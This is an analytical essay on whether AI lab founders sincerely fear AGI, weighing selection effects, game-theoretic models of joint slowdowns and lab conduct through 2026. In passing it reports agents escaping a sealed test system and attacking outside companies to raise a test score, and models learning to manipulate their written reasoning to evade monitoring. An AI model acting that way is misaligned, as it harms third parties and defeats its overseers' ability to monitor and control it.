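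Finally, Ng says he has seen people give mild warnings, get praise for them and become more alarmist over time, partly because they feel bound to stay consistent with what they said before. Such people would sincerely believe their warnings. Ng also writes that any specific person's motives are "hard to guess" and that he prefers to argue about policies.

His letter therefore supports the claim that warnings are useful to some of the people who make them. Showing that the warnings are insincere would require separate evidence that the founders would not make them if they were not useful.

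*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that this second claim is clearly false. Its main evidence is that the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence, when he did not work in the technology industry. In a July 2017 podcast, while an employee of OpenAI, he said he hoped the organizations building AI would cooperate, because he feared an arms race. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with nothing to sell, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more.

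This argument is persuasive about Amodei but a little less so about Altman, because Altman's warnings were useful to him before he had an AI company. Within months of his 2015 blog posts, he was asking Musk, who shared his fear, to support a new lab, and the warnings helped raise OpenAI's first funding. But Altman could not easily have planned this when he wrote the posts, and the simplest explanation is that he and Musk were both worried.

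If talk of extinction were good for the technology business in general, more executives would use it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* surveyed the heads of the largest technology companies in late 2024 and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings when they first met in 2014, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. However, these executives had different products from the labs, and a lab that sells itself as safer than its rivals might benefit from a reputation for caution that would be of no use to a chipmaker.

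The evidence about regulation is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, which could have put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. But If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* points out that he did not list extinction among his areas of concern there. He would have had reason to mention it if he had been using fear of extinction to win protective rules. The following year, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. Anthropic gave a revised version cautious support.

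Obsolete attributed the founders' milder tone in 2023 and 2024 to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If so, business interests were softening the warnings then. By the autumn of 2026 the founders were warning loudly again, with far more money at stake. Neither the hype explanation nor Obsolete's predicts both changes in tone very well.

Krueger's view seems the most reasonable. He told the Canadian committee that the story that AI warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", but that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. A founder can sincerely fear AGI and also notice that saying so impresses recruits. Noticing this may affect when he speaks and to whom, even though it isn't why he holds the belief.

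### How selection produces confident founders

Unlike money, power and hype, which are claims about founders' motives, selection is a claim about who becomes a founder. People who thought the danger was too great did not start labs, so the people running labs are those who found it acceptable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have the talent and contacts to start a frontier lab. Each thinks hard about the danger and estimates it honestly. None would start a lab if they thought the risk of catastrophe was above 20 percent or AGI was too far off to build.

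| What they believe | People | Estimated risk | Who starts a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | 400 | 1% | Nobody |
| AGI is near and fairly safe | 200 | 10% | Ten who find the money |
| AGI is near and dangerous | 200 | 30% | Nobody |
| AGI is near and very dangerous | 200 | 60% | Nobody |

All ten founders put the risk at 10 percent, while the 600 people who expect AGI soon put it at 33 percent on average. If the errors in those 600 estimates cancel out, the true risk is 33 percent, and every founder has underestimated it by more than two-thirds.

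Nobody in this example has deceived himself or anyone else. A reporter who interviewed the ten founders and read their old emails would find that they were sincere and had believed the same things before they had companies. That would be good evidence against self-justification, but it wouldn't help him judge whether selection had occurred.

In the example, the founders also end up more worried than most people in business, because someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has no reason to fear it or build it. They are still less worried than their critics, because the most frightened people stayed out.

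Some people did stay out of the frontier labs, or left them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that before OpenAI existed, they told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 at the risk of losing $2 million in equity, puts the chance of doom at about 80 percent. Both estimates are far higher than Amodei's or Musk's.

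But Christiano and Kokotajlo are prominent partly because they are so worried. The founders do not look especially calm compared with AI researchers in general, since more than half of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the danger at 10 percent or more, much as the founders do. If selection shaped this group, it may have favored people who were confident that they personally could reduce the danger more than people who thought the danger was low. Nobody seems to have run the best test, which would be to find people who seriously considered starting a frontier lab around 2015 but decided against it, and ask them why.

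Selection can continue inside a company. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that would avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander writes that Amodei led a faction that cared more about safety and usually lost. Over the next few years, Amodei and several colleagues left. This is one side's recollection, and Brockman might describe it very differently. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI became more commercial partly because of who stayed, which didn't require anyone there to change their mind.

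Selection can explain why founders as a group accept the risk, but not why Altman or Amodei in particular came to accept it. To explain that, we still need their reasons, whether good or bad.

### What a different leader could change

The last rival explanation is that the race would look much the same whoever led the labs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for Musk that AGI's economic value creates enormous incentives to be first, and that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". When asked, Russell agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing AGI.

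OpenAI's early history supports him. In 2017 its four main founders distrusted one another but agreed that the nonprofit could not raise enough money. Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost up to $10 billion, while Musk's donations over five years came to about $38 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved nearly all of its technology and staff into it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year for a share of profits of up to $20 billion, then $10 billion more in 2023. It did so even though Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, had written in 2018 that he could not imagine OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

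The need for capital explains well why OpenAI became a business, but not why it was founded. Nothing forced Altman and Musk to start a second major lab in 2015, and few other people could have started one. Investors are also less uniform than this account suggests, since some have put billions of dollars into Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

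In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tried to measure how much individual leaders matter. They followed about 500 top managers who had moved between large American companies. Habits that followed a manager to a new company could be separated from the company's own influence. They found that some managers consistently borrowed more, for example, or bought more companies. Accounting for who the managers were raised the share of variation they could explain from 72 to 77 percent for return on assets, and from 25 to 36 percent for the number of acquisitions.

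So managers mattered, but the company and its circumstances affected profitability far more. Even this may overstate managers' influence, because a board that wants acquisitions will hire someone known for making them. In 2013, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this by studying chief executives whose departures the board had not timed, such as those who died or fell ill. Company policies changed no more than usual afterward.

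These were mostly hired managers at established companies, and founders often have more power. Research on countries suggests that replacing a leader changes more when the leader has more power. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents. Economic growth tended to change after an autocrat died, but they detected no such effect in democracies. By analogy, replacing Musk, who controls xAI, should change more than replacing Hassabis, who answers to Google.

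In November 2023, two days after firing Altman, OpenAI's board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Shear had written two months earlier that if AI was then developing at a speed of 10, the world should aim for 1 or 2. The staff revolt brought Altman back before Shear could slow anything. The episode shows how little a chief executive can do if employees and investors reject him. But they rejected Shear because they wanted Altman, so it also shows how much one person mattered to that company.

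A new leader who kept the staff's confidence could still delay a release, give safety researchers more computing power, let outsiders test models or support a law that his predecessor opposed. But he could not stop rival labs or foreign governments, and if he fell far behind, investors would fund someone else.

His beliefs would matter most if the labs were negotiating a joint slowdown. The four biggest labs endorsed one in September 2026, and they probably would not have done so if all their heads had been as unworried about AI as Jensen Huang.

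## What founders' conduct shows about their motives

A founder who endorses a joint slowdown gives up nothing until somebody acts on it. His actions before and after the endorsement are better evidence of his motives, as long as different motives would lead to different actions. The table's predictions for three situations are inferences, and each row assumes that one motive outweighs the rest.

| What matters most to him | Others offer a slowdown that everyone can verify | The danger grows | A careful rival is ahead |
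|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Accepts, and helps set up the inspections | Slows down, even at some cost | Stops competing and offers help |
| Being first | Refuses, unless it would lock in his lead | Keeps going | Speeds up |
| Money | Accepts if it protects his profits | Slows down if customers, courts or investors would punish him | Competes, or sells at a good price |
| Fear of rivals | Accepts if he trusts the inspections | Speeds up if he thinks his rivals are reckless | Stops if he trusts this rival |

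In Tan's model, a frightened founder might speed up because greater danger makes it more urgent to build AGI before a careless rival does. So a founder who hurries as the danger grows may still be taking it seriously. The motives are easiest to tell apart when a careful rival is ahead, but founders rarely agree that a rival is careful.

### Would each lab stop if the others did?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation in July 2026 as the "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player prefers to race even if the other slows down. The labs' leaders instead say they would slow down if they could be sure the others would, which describes an assurance game. The table shows invented payoffs for one lab facing one rival, and higher numbers are better.

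| Game | Its choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance game | Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Race | 3 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ in only one number. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lab would rather race alone than slow down together, so it races whatever it expects its rival to do. In the assurance game, its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to slow down. If *p* is the chance that the rival does, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

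An agreement to slow down is harder to trust when more labs are involved. Suppose a founder faces four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, and one cheat is enough to spoil the agreement. The chance that all four keep their word is 65.6 percent (0.9⁴), just short of the two-thirds he needs before he will slow down. So five founders could all keep racing even if they all wanted to slow down.

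In both games, if inspectors could catch a cheating lab before it gained anything, no lab could race alone, and the only outcomes left would be slowing down together (4) or racing together (2). Either kind of founder would choose to slow down, so signing a fully verifiable agreement would not show which game he had been playing. We can learn more from what he does before such inspections exist, such as whether he lets inspectors into his own lab first or makes concessions that his rivals don't match.

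### Promises made before 2026

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Amodei all worked at OpenAI at the time.

Events in 2026 came close to testing this promise. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's own leaders openly invoked the arrival of AGI. That month, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical essay on Amodei's proposals, wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's best public model first and OpenAI's second. OpenAI has not offered to stop competing. It could reply that Anthropic's lead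 is small, or that Anthropic is not the careful project the charter describes. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a rival qualifies, so they can choose whether the clause binds them.

Musk's conduct in 2023 is harder to reconcile with his words. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, though he had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. He announced the company in July. He later said he had not expected anyone to agree to a pause and had signed to put his view on record.

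Musk did not break the letter's terms, because xAI's first model was weaker than GPT-4 and came out that November, after the six months would have ended. But a pause at GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI and let a newcomer catch up. His support for the pause is equally consistent with a wish to win and a sincere fear of what OpenAI would do with its lead.

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and the company pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge applied regardless of what other labs did, except in extreme emergencies such as a rogue state's reckless project. As far as outsiders know, the pledge never forced Anthropic to stop training a model.

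In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Anthropic could fairly say that it had hoped other labs and governments would adopt similar rules, and they mostly had not. But a promise to pause matters only when the lab would lose something by keeping it, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming more dangerous. In terms of the two games, Anthropic had first promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals did, and now said that its choice depended on what they did.

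### From Anthropic's June proposal to the July petition

In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. Its reason for not pausing alone, Quartz (2026) reported, was that this would change who led the field without creating the wider deliberation needed. Anthropic wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had stopped. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so both companies were waiting for others to act first.

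On July 11 protesters marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. Their single demand, Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, was that every major lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. A founder who really is in an assurance game could accept this without losing anything, because it would bind him only once everyone else had stopped. Hassabis had come close to making this commitment in January, when he told Bloomberg he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined.

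In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks people can build it safely. If China stopped too, only the first reason would disappear. He would apparently accept a joint slowdown but refuse a joint stop, so rivals cannot be his whole reason for building AI.

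Ten days after the march, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test system, got online and attacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training.

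The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28. Amodei, Legg and Sutskever signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, OpenAI and Anthropic both officially backed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signers wanted tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not promise to slow down themselves.

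The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, found merit in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. The signers' petition answered that competition puts any lab that slows down alone at a disadvantage. That is true in both games, so it doesn't show whether a signer would slow down if the others did too.

### "An Alien Mind" and "We Must Pace the Frontier"

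OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the company's website, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By alignment he meant getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki is not a founder, but he runs the research that Altman and Brockman are responsible for.

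Pachocki's alarm had technical grounds. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. It does not train on that reasoning, so a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable because the models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing any of it down.

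He was also candid about why OpenAI kept going. Around 2017 its researchers concluded that only far more computing power would let them be at the frontier and influence what AGI did to the world. In 2026 he gave almost the same reason for OpenAI's focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors: "we believe it is the only way to remain at the frontier". In the next paragraph he denied that greatly speeding up research was the right thing for the field to do collectively.

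These statements are consistent if Pachocki is in an assurance game, where a person can regret the race and still take part. He also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defenses against other people's AI, and warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He promised that OpenAI would, on its own, withhold further scaling "as needed", but did not say what would make that necessary.

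OpenAI's other announcements that week suggested the opposite. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the day the essay appeared, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Two days later, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

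Amodei published his first pacing essay on September 12. He said two things had changed his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

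Amodei also explained that he had not wanted to slow down in 2023 because he thought a pause "made little sense" when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable and testable, since it implies that his view should change as models improve, and his view did change. His critics could reply that a pause in 2023 would also have delayed the dangerous models.

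Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei pointed out that some agreements between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. This obstacle is real, because antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

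Altman replied on X the same day, saying that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. In his interview with *Fortune*, he acknowledged that AI could escape human control and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. Umoh observed that Amodei's limits depended on the whole industry and that at some point a warning has to change what a company does.

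Karpf gave a more commercial interpretation. Anthropic was ahead, was preparing to go public and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that bound everyone would suit such a company, and Amodei wrote that developers could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also responded favorably. If the proposal simply protected the leader, they should have opposed it, unless they feared falling further behind or expected nothing to come of it.

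### What the labs did next

The labs' first joint commitment was much weaker than Amodei's plan. On September 29 President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, including Musk, Brockman and Amodei, and they agreed to a voluntary accord. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, lists internal monitoring, independent reviews and board oversight among its terms, none of them legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration had already ruled out a pause three weeks earlier, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

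In the autumn, Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals for pacing AI that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to pace AI at all, and harder still to get every frontier developer to agree on a joint approach.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Nobody had promised to stop, so the releases broke no promise, but an endorsement of pacing in September had not kept either company from releasing a stronger model within about ten weeks.

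On November 22 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common metric, so that labs could agree on how capable their models should be allowed to get. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Pachocki argued that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and easy to game, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026).

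Kaplan was positive but hesitant. He said that perplexity doesn't track a model's full range of abilities, that labs can game it, and that limiting it might push them toward post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. A lab could then respect the limit and still make its model much better at hacking. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once. These objections look correct, though a lab that wanted the talks to fail could also raise them. Anthropic later shared information about its own perplexity scores, which is some evidence that it was not just stalling.

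The largest sacrifice came on November 30, with Amodei's second essay. Anthropic said it would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as his own company had promised.

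A founder in an assurance game might behave this way, giving up a little to build trust while keeping most of his position, but so might someone who wanted a reputation for restraint without giving up much. According to Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it means we can't assume the delay cost the company's owners anything.

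Altman and Brockman published their own proposals a few hours later. In *Today's AI safety posts*, a software developer's blog, Reece (2026) wrote that Amodei seemed more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it should ever get. Many members of the public thought neither side was sincere. 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic wanted a federal charter like a bank's and OpenAI wanted a freeze before it ran out of cash.

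By early December the labs still had not agreed on a common limit. Pachocki said the labs wanted to slow down, but that any company that did so alone might hand control of the technology's future to one that did not.

### Jacob Coxon and the statement against Anthropic

Some people who shared the founders' fears stopped working on AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence. Parekh, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027 and was quitting the industry altogether, rather than starting a safer lab as Amodei and Sutskever had done when they left OpenAI.

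His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The two men had seen much of the same evidence and drew opposite conclusions about what to do, so a high estimate of the danger does not settle whether a person should leave. Umoh relates the choice to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an institution that is going wrong) and voice (staying to change it). She adds that the longer someone has taken part, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a wish for absolution.

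Coxon's resignation shows that a person inside the race can leave it, but it shows little about what a founder could achieve by leaving. Anthropic could replace one researcher. A founder who closed his lab would remove a competitor, while one who resigned might leave the lab to someone less careful.

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that drafted the 2023 statement on extinction, organized a new statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the pledge that the company dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI development to go faster, so they did not all object to Anthropic for the same reason.

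In his second essay, published twelve days later, Amodei answered much of this charge, whether or not he meant it as a reply. He conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic had made many mistakes. But he thought its record supported the strategy he calls a race to the top, in which a successful and careful lab pushes its rivals to copy its precautions. As evidence, he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

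If this is accurate, Anthropic has some of the influence that could justify entering the race. But Amodei also wrote that the strategy works to some extent for a lab that isn't in the lead. In response, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads others to do both. He considered this a bad trade-off if even the best lab's precautions are inadequate. By Amodei's account, Anthropic could keep much of its influence in second place, so influence alone does not explain why it has to be first.

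### Trapped by rivals, or glad of the condition?

The founders' defenders can describe them as conditional cooperators, people who will slow down if others do, and can argue that they have done most of what they safely could. Anthropic let in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, OpenAI published its perplexity scores, and both companies delayed some training. Antitrust law, the White House and uncertainty about China all hindered larger steps.

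A skeptic would say that the condition for pausing serves as a reason to continue. Anthropic's version has become harder to meet. In 2023 the company said it would pause if its own safeguards fell behind. By June 2026 its condition was that several labs in several countries pause together, with a system for checking all of them. Someone who didn't want to stop would find such a condition convenient, because he could sincerely support it and still expect never to have to pause. Anthropic could answer that it had learned how little pausing alone would achieve.

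Lobbying gives the skeptic better evidence, at least about OpenAI. A founder who would accept limits if his rivals did needs inspections, because without them he can't trust their promises. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require, and it may have had good objections to particular bills. But a company that asks for shared limits while fighting compulsory audits of itself is behaving as though it wants every lab inspected except its own.

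A founder who promises to slow down if other labs do could make the skeptic's reading easier to test by naming the labs that would have to join, the inspections he would trust and the date by which he would start. If he never says which labs he means, nobody can accuse him of breaking the promise. Anthropic's June proposal came closest to setting out such terms, but it did not say how many labs would be enough.

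### Explanations that the record weakens

The events of 2026 are the strongest evidence that the founders can slow down. OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic put off a major training run for weeks. Neither company collapsed or lost its place at the frontier. A founder can no longer say that competition rules out any delay, though a six-week delay doesn't show that his company could survive a two-year one.

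The founders' conduct also fits poorly with a simple wish to be first no matter what. A founder who wanted only that would not have delayed his next model or published figures that helped rivals judge his progress. But the sacrifices were small, and Anthropic made its largest one when it was already ahead. The record is still consistent with a founder who badly wants to win and will give up a few weeks for safety.

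The idea that a founder puts safety above everything else explains this conduct no better. Such a founder might have kept a pledge to pause even when it hurt the company, or accepted a wait of 60 days instead of 14. Amodei would reply that losing the lead would make the world less safe. Nothing in the record refutes that, but the argument is weak because it would excuse almost any decision that kept Anthropic in the lead.

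Founders' financial and safety motives are hard to tell apart because they often favored the same decision. The Hugging Face attack was both dangerous and a liability for a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Investors may have welcomed Anthropic's delay. Fear of rivals and ambition are just as hard to distinguish, since either would make a founder keep racing until everyone stops. To separate them, we would need to see a founder refuse a slowdown that his rivals had accepted and inspectors could verify, or join one that left him permanently in second place, but nobody has yet offered any of these founders that choice.
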